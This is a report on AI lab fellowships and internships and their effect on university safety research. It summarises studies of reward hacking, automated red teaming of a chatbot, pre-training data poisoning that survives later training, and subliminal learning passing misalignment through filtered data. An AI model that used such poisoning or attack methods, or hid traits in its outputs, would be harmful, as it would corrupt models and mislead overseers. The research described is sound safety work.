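Applicants didn't need any experience in alignment, so a student working on another part of machine learning could use the fellowship to change subject. OpenAI was particularly interested in interpretability, scalable oversight and "weak-to-strong generalization", which is the study of whether a strong model can learn the right behavior from a weaker supervisor. In OpenAI's example, a model writes a million lines of complicated code, and people are the weaker supervisor because they could not reliably check the code before running it.

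OpenAI told applicants that it generally hoped to pay the computing money directly to students, not through their universities, so that students could decide how to use it. Universities often keep part of a research grant for overheads, so this probably gave students more to spend. Departments, however, gained less shared equipment or income than they might have from an ordinary grant. The research budget of $75,000 comes to $6,250 a month, less than half of what Anthropic now budgets for each fellow's computing. But it would have made a big difference in the many university groups that have no money for cloud computing.

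Students only had to send a short email about their progress each quarter and make their results public at the end. OpenAI didn't assign them individual mentors, but it planned a shared Slack workspace and office hours with its researchers. Of all OpenAI's programs, this one was the best suited to helping universities, because the students stayed in their departments and anyone could build on the results. Even if a student joined a lab after graduating, the university would have had at least a year of safety research from them.

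It is hard to tell how well the fellowship worked, because OpenAI does not seem to have published a list of the students it chose. Some could probably be found through the funding acknowledgments in their papers, but that would miss anyone who published nothing and make the fellowship look more productive than it was.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team behind the fellowship, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team, five months after announcing the grants. Students who had just started their year would have lost the people most likely to advise them. They could presumably continue their research, since they worked at universities and controlled their own computing budgets, but it is unclear whether OpenAI kept up the office hours or changed the payments. OpenAI had hoped to continue the fellowship beyond the first year if it went well, but does not seem to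 have announced another round.

### The Safety Fellowship

OpenAI announced its next fellowship for outside safety researchers more than two years later, on April 6, 2026. The Safety Fellowship is a pilot scheduled to run from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and regular mentoring from OpenAI staff. They can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* describes as a nonprofit that supports AI safety research. Constellation also handled applicants' questions.

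OpenAI expected each fellow to produce a substantial piece of research by the end of the program, such as a paper, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) or a dataset. It particularly wanted empirical work that other researchers could use. It invited applicants from computer science, social science, cybersecurity and human-computer interaction. It cared more about research ability than credentials, but it required references, which may favor applicants who already know someone in the field.

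The Safety Fellowship is less than half as long as the Superalignment Fellowship and has no particular connection to universities. A doctoral student, a professor on leave and an engineer between jobs could all apply. Fellows spend their time among other safety researchers, in person or online, which should help them find collaborators and employers. The Superalignment Fellowship offered less of this contact but let students keep working with their own supervisors.

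Fellows don't have access to OpenAI's internal systems. They can test how its public models behave or develop ways of supervising AI agents, and they can continue this work elsewhere if they can pay to use the models. But they can't inspect a model before its release or examine the company's own monitoring from the inside. That research depends on OpenAI's employees or on outsiders given more access.

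Criticism of the fellowship began the day OpenAI announced it, and came to include this limit. A few hours before the announcement, *The New Yorker* had published an investigation of OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), they reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team and its AGI Readiness team, which worked on preparing for highly capable AI, and that it no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its US tax filings. Farrow drew attention to the timing of the announcement on social media.

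The Next Web added that OpenAI had disbanded another team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026, after 16 months. It argued that the fellowship had outside researchers work on safety at arm's length and did not rebuild what the company had lost internally. When the article was published, OpenAI had not publicly answered the investigation's specific claims.

The timing proves little about why OpenAI created the fellowship. The company had to arrange mentors, office space and an application process first, so it must have planned the program before that day. It could still have chosen the date to soften the article's effect, since the reporters had already approached it for interviews. The concern about internal teams is more serious, because a few months of outside research can't replace permanent staff who can study unreleased models and object to a launch. But OpenAI did not present the fellowship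 as a replacement, and outside research can be valuable even when a company's internal work is weak. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) places the fellowship among a growing number of programs through which AI companies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, support research by outsiders.

OpenAI planned to notify successful applicants by July 25, 2026, but does not seem to have published their names or backgrounds, so it is unclear how many came from universities or how many were already working on safety. The first fellows are still in the program, and it is too early to know what they will do afterward.

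## PhD internships at lab safety teams

Unlike OpenAI's safety fellows, PhD interns work on a lab's own teams. They have a thesis to finish afterward, so internships are a more natural way than residencies to bring research from labs to universities.

### How an internship works

Google DeepMind takes doctoral interns for safety research in 2026. In June, Timo Kaufmann, a PhD student at LMU Munich, began six months with its Amplified Oversight team in London, according to LMU's *Timo Kaufmann at Google DeepMind as a Student Researcher* (2026). The team studies how people can reliably supervise increasingly capable AI models. OpenAI also hires doctoral students, but its *Software Engineer Systems Research Intern* posting for summer 2026 is for people who study subjects such as databases, compilers and distributed systems. The internship pays $67 an hour, or about $2,700 for a 40-hour week.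 OpenAI introduced its Safety Fellowship for outside safety researchers that year.

Students apply to Google with a CV and a university transcript. Google DeepMind tells them that Google will consider them for suitable positions across all its AI teams, so a student who hopes to work on safety could get an offer to work on something else. Some hosts also look for students directly. Google DeepMind's undated *DeepMind Student Intern Interest Form*, for internships on machine learning, safety, security and privacy, asks students to describe their most exciting recent project, and a project by someone else that they enjoyed reading about and why. A link to publications is optional. These questions give a student with good judgment and few papers a better chance than a CV would.

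The host largely controls the research. Google's *Student Researcher, PhD, Winter/Summer 2026* describes the projects as "aligned to company priorities", and interns at Google DeepMind spend at least four days a week with the host team. The university supervisor can usually decide whether the student may take the time away and whether the results belong in the thesis, but may have little influence over the project. Other routes can be more flexible. MATS's *Tomek Korbak, Micah Carroll*, a page for a project with OpenAI mentors, says doctoral students can work on a paper for their thesis.

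The contract also limits what an intern can keep and publish. Employers usually own the code and inventions their employees produce at work, and labs normally review papers before researchers submit them. Google's program page and job postings don't give these terms, so a student has to ask about them before accepting. A delayed approval can hurt an intern more than a permanent employee, because the intern may need the paper to graduate and has less influence after leaving.

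Even senior staff can find it hard to publish. Nicholas Carlini moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in 2025, partly because he was frustrated by the difficulty of publishing his research, as Willison noted in *Career Update*.

After the student leaves, co-authors may finish the paper over the following months, but new experiments have to use what the university can provide. How much this matters depends on the research, as the work of three doctoral students at DeepMind shows.

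### Krueger and reward modeling

David Krueger interned at DeepMind in 2018 while he was a doctoral student at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. According to an author note, he worked on *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* during the internship. The paper's first author was Jan Leike, who later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) addresses a problem with reinforcement learning. A video game has a score for the system to maximize, but most useful tasks don't, and a badly chosen substitute can lead to reward hacking. The paper proposes learning the score from people. A person judges what an AI agent does, a separate "reward model" learns to predict those judgments, and the agent trains to earn high rewards from this model. Both train at the same time, so the person can correct the reward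 model as the agent's behavior changes. The person doesn't need to judge everything the agent does, or know how to do the task.

The proposal depends on two assumptions: that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. The second can fail for a yes-or-no question, since checking the answer may be as hard as finding it. Asking for an explanation as well should help, because people can usually check an explanation more easily than they can write one.

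Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling for tasks that are too complicated for a person to judge unaided. In this approach, an agent that people have already trained helps them judge the next one. For example, someone who can't check a large computer program might use one agent to search it for bugs, then use the findings to train a better programming agent.

The paper was a research agenda, and its authors stressed that success was not guaranteed. The basic method has since become important, and OpenAI used a reward model to train InstructGPT, for example. The recursive version, a form of scalable oversight, has had less success. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress on scalable oversight in limited settings but no documented case of a leading lab using such protocols in production.

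Reward models also have weaknesses. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving tried to measure how uncertain a reward model was, so that researchers could ask people about the cases where answers would improve it most. They struggled to beat simple methods, and Irving called the work "a partial negative result" in the AXRP podcast episode *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022). Mila lists Krueger's publications, including one whose title contains the phrase "low training error does not guarantee low regret". This means a reward model can fit its training data well and still lead an agent to behave much worse than it could.

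Krueger continued working on reward modeling as an assistant professor at Cambridge. He named it among his main interests in Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* and considered it one of the most promising approaches to alignment in the short term. He also co-wrote papers on how agents exploit flawed rewards and can learn the wrong goal.

His Cambridge group had far less equipment than DeepMind. In February 2021, a funder gave the group $200,000 for computing. According to the funder's page about the grant, *David Krueger*, the group had fewer than two GPUs per member, none of them state of the art. The funder hoped that a professor of AI safety would train a steady supply of new researchers. An intern who becomes a professor can therefore have a much larger effect on universities than one who only finishes a degree.

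Krueger has since been a research director at the UK government's AI Security Institute and is now an assistant professor at the University of Montreal (CIFAR, *David Krueger*). He also runs Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk (Manifund, *David Krueger*), and is on leave from his faculty post for 2026.

He was interested in safety before the internship. He told the Future of Life Institute that he had entered AI because he worried about its effects on society, particularly the most extreme risks. At most, DeepMind gave him a research topic and collaborators.

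### Hendrycks and AugMix

The evidence that *AugMix* came from an internship is weaker. The paper lists Dan Hendrycks under DeepMind but gives his email address at Berkeley, where he was a doctoral student, and has no note about an internship. An online profile, YesPress' *Dan Hendrycks*, dates the work to an internship at DeepMind. That fits the affiliations, but the profile is not a strong source.

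*AugMix* is about distributional shift. The error rate of modern image classifiers was 22% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and rose to 64% on copies with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage. A network trained on damaged images tends to memorize the particular kinds of damage and still fails on others.

Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, proposed training on varied mixtures of each image. The method normally makes three altered copies and applies between one and three random operations to each, such as rotating it or reducing its range of colors. It blends the copies in random proportions and then blends the result with the original, which keeps the picture recognizable. It does this twice for every image and trains the network to minimize

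L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀; p₁; p₂)

Here p₀ is the set of probabilities the network gives to the possible labels for the original image, and p₁ and p₂ are the corresponding probabilities for the two mixtures. The first term is the usual penalty for giving the correct label y a low probability. The second, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the three predictions are from their average, and is zero when they agree. λ sets the weight of the second term.

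To keep the test fair, the researchers left out operations that resembled the damage in the test images. On damaged versions of the small CIFAR-10 images, their method cut the average error across four kinds of network from 29.0% with standard training to 12.5%. The next best method had an error of 23.5%. Adversarial training, which had held up better than Thermometer Encoding, lowered the error only to 27.2%, so this defense against deliberate attacks gave little protection against ordinary damage.

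*AugMix* was easy to keep working on at a university after the internship. Google released the code, the images came from standard research datasets, and the method added little computation to training. A group with a few GPUs could use it on small images without further help from a lab.

Hendrycks brought the topic to DeepMind from his university. He had already helped to create the damaged test sets and had written about robustness with Justin Gilmer, one of two former Google residents among his co-authors on *AugMix*. One of his university supervisors, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Dan Hendrycks*, was Jacob Steinhardt, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. DeepMind supplied collaborators for the next step.

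Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and did not take a lab job or a faculty post after his PhD. According to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), he has advised Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, since 2023 for a symbolic salary of $1 and no shares. Norman Mu, the joint first author, worked at Google at the time and later did a PhD on AI robustness at Berkeley. By early 2025 Mu was working on safety at xAI, according to the profile *Norman Mu*.

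### Perez and automated red teaming

Ethan Perez was a doctoral student at New York University when he led the research for *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. The paper lists him under both DeepMind and the university, and he thanks two outside funders for fellowships. His biographies mention time at DeepMind but don't call it an internship, so his formal status is unclear. In practice the arrangement resembled an internship, since Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind supervised his work.

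Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. Companies had relied on people to write the attacks, which was slow and expensive. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used one language model to write questions for another, and a classifier to estimate whether each answer was offensive.

The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. In the simplest version, the researchers gave the attacking model the start of a list of "questions to ask someone" and let it continue. It wrote 500,000 questions, and more than 18,000 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) were classified as offensive by the classifier.

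The researchers then used reinforcement learning to make the attacker more effective. They trained it to increase E[r(x, y)], where x is its question, y is the chatbot's reply, r(x, y) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is offensive, and E is the average over many questions. A penalty discouraged the attacker from straying too far from how it wrote before this training.

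With a light penalty, more than 40% of the replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the attacker had learned to repeat a question the chatbot answered badly, about what it would do if it were invisible. The simpler methods found fewer failures per question but a wider variety.

The 500,000 simple questions also revealed a privacy problem, as 1,709 of the chatbot's replies repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data. In a separate test, the chatbot sometimes gave out a real person's or hospital's phone number as its own.

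University groups could not repeat the main experiment without access to Gopher, but they could use the method, which needs only a chatbot's replies. Perez and colleagues found that smaller attacking models also worked. They recognized that outsiders could use the method to attack commercial chatbots on a large scale.

Others soon developed the idea. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) released 38,961 attacks and found that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other types tested showed no such trend. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), from a team led by researchers at MIT, compared an automated attacker with people. None of the people got a response that a classifier rated more than 50% likely to be toxic.

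That comparison may overstate the automated attacker's success, because at least one of the answers counted as a success was harmless and the classifier had misjudged it. The target had politely answered a question about friendship with a cat by explaining that cats can't be friends with humans, and the classifier rated this almost 99% likely to be toxic.

Irving had discussed this problem on AXRP. He thought a classifier with many false alarms was still useful because it could reduce a huge number of replies to a short list for people to check. Missed failures are more serious because nobody looks at them.

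Perez joined Anthropic in 2022 after writing a thesis on correcting undesirable behavior in language models, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez*. He now leads a team at Anthropic and mentors MATS fellows. On the online forum LessWrong, he lists automated red teaming and constitutional classifiers among his past work. These classifiers are filters that block attempts to get around a model's safeguards. He has also kept some connection with his university, New York University, where he spends time on safety research with Sam Bowman's group, according to Underline's *Ethan Perez*, which describes him as an Anthropic scientist.

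### More recent interns

Javier Rando interned with Meta's GenAI Safety & Trust team in summer 2024 while he was a doctoral student at ETH Zurich. According to his home page, he then joined Anthropic as a safety researcher before finishing his PhD. His interests include data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text where a company is likely to collect it for training.

That October, Rando and others published *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). The timing fits his internship, but it is unclear whether the work was part of it. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarizes the paper as showing that an attacker who controls 0.1% of a model's initial training data can plant behavior that survives later training with human feedback.

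A year later, Rando was a core contributor to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The researchers' main finding is worrying because it means an attacker doesn't need to plant proportionally more text as training sets grow. They trained some of their models on a publicly funded computing cluster at the University of Birmingham, so universities can still contribute to this kind of research when some of the people doing it have moved to labs.

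Yihao Xue's internship, by contrast, moved away from safety. Xue did a PhD at UCLA on robustness and how models handle unfamiliar data, and received one of OpenAI's Superalignment grants. From June 2025 to January 2026, Xue was a student researcher at Google, working on improving the reasoning of Gemini models by using more computation when they answer. Xue is now a research scientist at Google and works on getting several Gemini agents to cooperate, which, like the internship project, is mainly capabilities research.

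Kaufmann's internship at Google DeepMind was due to end in early December 2026. It is too soon to know whether he will publish the work, use it in his thesis or continue it in Munich.

### Carrying topics back, or a long job interview

PhD internships could help universities by starting safety research in groups that have never worked on it. A student who spends months with a safety team learns which problems its researchers consider important and how they study them. Back in the department, the student can continue the work, interest a supervisor in it and explain it to other students.

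The less generous view is that an internship is a long job interview. The lab gets months of direct experience with a candidate, which Teichman's interviewees valued highly. The student gets used to the lab's pay, colleagues and computing power shortly before choosing a job. The lab can benefit from this even if it doesn't make an offer when the internship ends.

Google's rule against converting internships into permanent posts makes an immediate offer less likely, but its posting doesn't bar former interns from applying for jobs later. Xue was working for Google within a year of finishing an internship there, although the terms may have been different in 2025.

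Stanislav Fort took longer to return to DeepMind. According to his home page, he was a Google AI resident and then an intern at DeepMind, where he worked partly on robustness. He later worked on Anthropic's Alignment team and at Stability AI before he joined Google DeepMind. A lab that counted only the interns it hired straight after their internships would miss him.

Perez and Rando both joined Anthropic after interning elsewhere. An internship can therefore help a competitor as much as the host, since a published paper and a reference from a respected researcher are useful anywhere. This also suggests that labs don't run internships only to fill their own jobs. They get several months of research from the student even if another employer hires them.

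Krueger is the only one of these students who clearly took an internship topic into a university career. Perez made a smaller contribution of this kind by collaborating with Bowman's group. Hendrycks brought his topic to his internship, and Xue switched from robustness to capabilities. The published methods have reached other groups more easily than the researchers have. The MIT team could build on automated red teaming without hiring Perez, and any group could download the code for *AugMix*.

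As with OpenAI's scholars, the people who are easiest to trace may not be typical, so these cases can't show how common each outcome is.

They also can't show whether an internship changes anyone's mind about a career, because students who already want to work at a lab are more likely to apply for an internship. To measure the internship's effect, researchers would need to compare interns with similar students who applied but narrowly missed a place, ask both groups about their plans beforehand, and record where they work and what they work on several years after the PhD. If researchers recorded only where people work, Xue and Rando would count as the same result, a lab job after an internship, even though only Rando stayed in safety research.

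## The Anthropic Fellows Program

The Anthropic Fellows Program began as a small pilot for people who wanted to move into safety research. It has since taken more than 200 fellows and added tracks that have little to do with safety. Its potential mentors now include Ethan Perez and Nicholas Carlini, who both did research at DeepMind before joining Anthropic.

### From the pilot to several cohorts a year

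Anthropic launched the program in December 2024, according to *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026). The previous year, its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, many of them published at leading conferences. Anthropic designed the pilot mainly for mid-career technical professionals, though anyone could apply. Fellows would work with Anthropic researchers for six months without becoming employees. They could have other obligations, such as coursework, but had to spend 40 hours a week on research, so a doctoral student would have had little time left for a thesis.

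For the cohort that started in October 2025, Anthropic guaranteed fellows only about two months in the program, with another four if the collaboration was going well. Fellows received $2,100 a week. An outside company employed them, which gave those in the US access to health insurance and a retirement plan. The short first stage let Anthropic end weak projects early, but it moved some of the risk to the fellows, who could count on only about $18,000 even if they had left a job or paused a degree.

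Anthropic dropped this arrangement in 2026. For the cohorts starting in May and July, it offered a full four months and raised the stipend to $3,850 a week, or a little over $65,000 in total. The computing budget for each fellow's experiments adds about $60,000. Constellation, which also hosts OpenAI's safety fellows, handles applications and runs the workspace in Berkeley.

Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, who need permission to work full time in the US, the UK or Canada. This probably keeps out many international doctoral students at American universities, because student visas restrict work outside the university.

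### Choosing people and projects

Fellows choose among projects that mentors pitch, but Anthropic narrows the list first. In 2025, Anthropic advertised for a program lead who would collect proposals from its researchers, get feedback on them, help select the best and match fellows with mentors. Fellows in the October 2025 cohort had to set aside several hours for matching, even if they started full-time work later.

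This system makes sense for beginners because choosing a good research question is difficult and an experienced mentor can rule out hopeless ones. It also means Anthropic largely decides what fellows study. Google's residents could propose their own projects, and OpenAI's Superalignment Fellowship let doctoral students stay with their own supervisors. A student who joins Anthropic's program may have to stop working on their thesis topic for four months.

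The selection process for October 2025 put a lot of weight on programming. Applicants took a 90-minute Python test and then a 55-minute coding interview that involved no machine learning. Those who passed had a 15-minute research discussion with a team lead and a five-hour take-home project. Anthropic also called their references and collected written comments from them. People without publications could therefore demonstrate their ability directly, but they still needed someone to vouch for them. For the cohort due to start in January 2027, Anthropic told applicants only that it might ask for references later in the process.

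### Papers and jobs

Anthropic has published more figures on its fellows than Google or OpenAI did on their residents and scholars. The figures are hard to compare because their wording and the group of fellows they cover keep changing.

The earliest figures cover the first cohort. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic announced on December 11, 2025 that 40% of the fellows in this cohort had joined the company full time and 80% had published their work as papers. Rumage puts the share who published at more than 80%. The table uses the planned size of the cohort, 10 to 15 people, because Anthropic does not seem to have published the actual size.

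| Date | Outcome | Fellows covered | Number of people implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80% or more published papers | First cohort | 8 or 9 out of 10, or 12 or 13 out of 15 |
| December 2025 | 40% or more joined Anthropic | First cohort | 4 or 5 out of 10, or 6 or 7 out of 15 |
| Around January 2026 | Over 40% received a full-time offer | "Previous cohorts" | Unknown |
| June 2026 | 25% to 50% received a full-time offer | "Previous cohorts" | Unknown |
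| Autumn 2026 | Over 65% published work | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 | More than 130 |
| Autumn 2026 | Over 35% joined Anthropic | Past cohorts | More than 70 if all 200 had finished, fewer if not |

Some people turn offers down, so the share of fellows who received one should be at least as high as the share who joined. The range of 25% to 50% also suggests that offers were much less common in some cohorts than in others, which the earlier figure of "over 40%" did not show.

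The latest hiring figure, "over 35%", covers only past cohorts, and Anthropic doesn't give their combined size. The figure would mean at least 71 hires if all 200 fellows had finished the program, or at least 53 if 50 of them were still in it. Either way, Anthropic has hired many more fellows than the handful from the first cohort.

The share of fellows with published work seems to have fallen from 80% to 65%, but later fellows may not have done worse. The newer figure seems to include everyone who has taken part, even people who have just started and can't be expected to have published. For example, if 130 of 200 participants had published, the overall rate would be 65%, but if all 130 were among 150 who had finished, the rate for finishers would be 87%. On the other hand, "published work" may be a looser standard than "papers", since Anthropic's examples include software tools.

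The number of papers is also unknown. Fellows often work together, so 130 people with published work could have produced far fewer than 130 papers. Anthropic has not compared its fellows with similar applicants it turned away, so the figures don't show how many fellows would have published or found safety jobs without the program.

### Subliminal learning

The fellows' best-known result is about distillation, in which a company makes a smaller or cheaper model by training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. Two fellows, Alex Cloud and Minh Le, worked with colleagues and with mentors including Samuel Marks and Owain Evans to show that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

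In the basic experiment, researchers give the teacher standing instructions (a system prompt) saying that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except properly formatted numbers. Then they train the student on the remaining lists and ask for its favorite animal. The student names owls much more often than before, although it has never seen the instruction about owls. A control student, trained on numbers from the same model without the instruction, doesn't show this change.

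*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the original filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data. Cloud, Le and colleagues also found the effect when they used computer code or written-out reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was misaligned behavior instead of a favorite animal. The result matters for safety because a company could train a new model on the outputs of a misaligned one, remove everything that looked suspicious, and still pass on the misalignment.

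Researchers at the University of Zurich (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reproduced the experiment on animal preferences in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They used 10,000 filtered replies per teacher and three small models that anyone can download. They also tested new preferences, including politicians. With one model, Qwen, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher with a preference for Trump named him in about 78%.

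They could not find the preference in the numbers. They trained a simple classifier to tell the lists of a teacher that preferred pandas from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

But the effect varied a lot. Some students became less likely to name the teacher's animal, including those whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers. The effect was weaker when the teacher produced chess moves instead of numbers, and Ministral, one of the three models, showed almost no effect on any task. Qwen's students also became less reliable in general. After training on numbers from an animal-loving teacher, they gave a straightforward answer to the question about animals only about half the time, down from 99%.

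Part of the explanation may be how researchers train the student. Many use LoRA, a cheap method that leaves a model's original weights alone and learns a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

Here W₀ is a table of the model's original weights, and B and A are much smaller tables that the training adjusts. The rank r sets how much detail the addition can hold, and α sets its strength. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) at the University of Chicago varied the rank in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8, and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at much lower or higher ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights instead.

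Nief and colleagues also found that the effect usually required the same system prompt in training and testing. In one test, a student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the original prompt, but in only 13% without it. The extra weights seemed to act mainly on the word "Qwen" in that prompt. Switching them off for that word alone removed most of the effect.

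*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a compatible account of what the student learns. It isolates a single direction in the model's internal activity. Shifting an untrained model's activity in this direction gave the model the teacher's preference, and removing the direction eliminated nearly all of the effect.

These results make subliminal learning look less dangerous in practice than it first seemed, though they don't rule the danger out. The Zurich and Chicago tests used small models and looked at harmless preferences, not misalignment. The original team got its most reliable results with OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA was responsible.

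It is also unclear how closely related the two models have to be. Anthropic describes the effect as occurring only when teacher and student share a base model. But *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites a 2026 study in which ordinary text, unlike numbers, carried a trait between models with different designs. In the paper's own experiments, each model in a series was trained on the output of the one before. When the first student picked up a trait, it faded only slowly in later ones.

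University researchers have taken up Cloud and Le's work, and within about a year they had repeated its main finding and discovered some of its limits. The Zurich team reported that the original code was well documented and ran with few changes. But they could not repeat the main experiments on OpenAI's models, because the company no longer offers fine-tuning for them.

### Tools for tracing circuits

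Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski worked on a different problem, how to see the steps by which a language model reaches an answer. Anthropic's researchers had already developed a method for this, as *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) and the fellows' own paper make clear, although Anthropic now credits fellows with introducing it. Hanna and Piotrowski built a version that outsiders could use, mentored by two of the method's developers, Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. Anthropic released this version on May 29, 2025, about ten weeks after the first cohort was due to start.

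The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of what influenced what inside the model for one prompt. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore use a transcoder, a second network that imitates part of the model but breaks that part's activity into many more "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to something a person can recognize.

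Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) use the phrase "The keys on the cabinet" as an example in *circuit-tracer*. The next word should be "are" because the subject is "keys", even though "cabinet" is closer. One feature in the small Google model they examined responds to the ends of plural subjects.

To measure the influence of one feature on another, the software holds some parts of the model fixed, including its attention, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier word. The rest of the calculation then becomes a simple sum. The influence of a source feature s on a later feature t is

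A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source feature is, and w(s→t) is how much the input to t changes when s changes slightly. The software repeats this for the words of the prompt, the active features and the most likely next words, then removes the weakest connections so that a person can read the graph.

Users look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly, then label the feature and group it with similar ones. They can test their interpretation by changing a feature and running the model again. For example, if switching off the feature for plural subjects made the model more likely to write "is", that would be evidence that the model had used that feature.

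The graphs leave out some of the model's computation. Because the software holds attention fixed, they can't show why the model attended to "keys". The transcoder is also an imperfect copy, so each graph includes "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. When much of the influence comes from these nodes, the graph may miss the mechanism that matters.

For universities, cost and ease of use may be as important as accuracy. Hanna and colleagues made the software work on models with up to 14 billion parameters, up from 2 billion in earlier open-source work. They also let people study small models on Google Colab or through Neuronpedia, a website for making graphs without writing code, so groups without their own GPUs can start using the method.

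Many researchers have built on this work. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which compares a model's graphs before and after someone edits a fact in it, needs circuit-tracer to make new graphs. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses 15 graphs from work by Hanna and others to test whether a language model can do the slow job of labeling graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends Hanna's version of the method to a model that handles images and text. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) treats circuit-tracer as the standard open-source version.

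The University of Amsterdam, where Hanna was a doctoral student, helped build the tools. Tübingen in Germany is another academic center working on the method. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training transcoders and making attribution graphs, acknowledges support from the Tübingen AI Center. It cites circuit-tracer, but a citation is weaker evidence of use than the software requirement in *Circuit-Diff*.

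Companies and nonprofits have been at least as prominent as universities. After the release, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the start-up Goodfire and two nonprofits, EleutherAI and Decode Research, worked on a joint project on circuits, according to Neuronpedia. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that a group called OpenMOSS had extended the graphs to cover attention, and that Hanna had worked with Zheng Zhao to make circuit-tracer compatible with transcoders from Meta. Another user, Michael Kenney, applied a technique from systems biology to the graphs.

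Academics would probably have had a public version of the method even without the fellowship, since EleutherAI released one around the same time. The fellows' version was easier to use, and Hanna was still improving it in April 2026, long after a six-month fellowship would have ended.

### Fellows who were doctoral students

Hanna is the clearest example of a fellow who went back to a university. The circuit-tracer paper, which appeared at a workshop in November 2025, listed him at Amsterdam. He has since written a paper with his mentor, Ameisen, on whether language models plan their rhymes in advance. Like Dan Hendrycks at DeepMind, he was already working on his topic before he came to the lab, having helped write software for finding circuits in 2024. The fellowship gave him access to the inventors of a new method, which he then made available to others.

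The same paper listed Piotrowski at Anthropic. Fellows aren't normally Anthropic employees, so he had probably joined the company by then. Two people who shared a project, mentors and first authorship therefore ended up at different kinds of institution, one at a university and the other at a lab.

Anthropic does not seem to have published how many fellows were doing PhDs, or how many of those returned to their degrees, gave them up or accepted jobs. The hiring figures would also combine students who join Anthropic after graduating with those who leave their PhDs early, as Javier Rando did after his internship at Meta.

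The program lasts four months, less time than Timo Kaufmann's internship at Google DeepMind, so it is fairly easy for fellows to go back afterward. But the stipend of $3,850 a week, the equivalent of about $200,000 a year, makes going back harder, and fellows who do well may receive a permanent offer just as they are deciding.

### Recruitment and the wider field

Anthropic has been open about wanting to hire fellows. In its posting for the 2026 safety cohorts, it sought people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic" and said that doing well might show they were a good fit. The program lead's duties in 2025 included helping place successful fellows in jobs at Anthropic and other safety organizations. Anthropic wrote at the time that the fellowship and similar programs had recently led to most of the Alignment Science team's new hires and most of its papers. A team that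 relies this much on such programs for staff would have reason to continue them even if they did nothing for universities.

Some of the research has also been directly useful to the company. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic made this a key part of the protections for its more dangerous models. The work was safety research, but it also solved a problem that Anthropic would otherwise have had to pay its own staff to work on.

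The program's expansion is stronger evidence that Anthropic uses it for general recruitment. In early 2026, Anthropic was advertising a separate fellowship in AI security, which is close to the program's original purpose. By June the program had five tracks: safety, security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy.

The systems and reinforcement learning tracks include work that is mainly capabilities research. WFH.team's *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning*, a copy of the posting for January 2027, lists possible projects such as building a simulator for AI chip workloads and creating training tasks that make Anthropic's model, Claude, better at something in the fellow's own field. Fellows may also build safety-related training tasks or study how models generalize.

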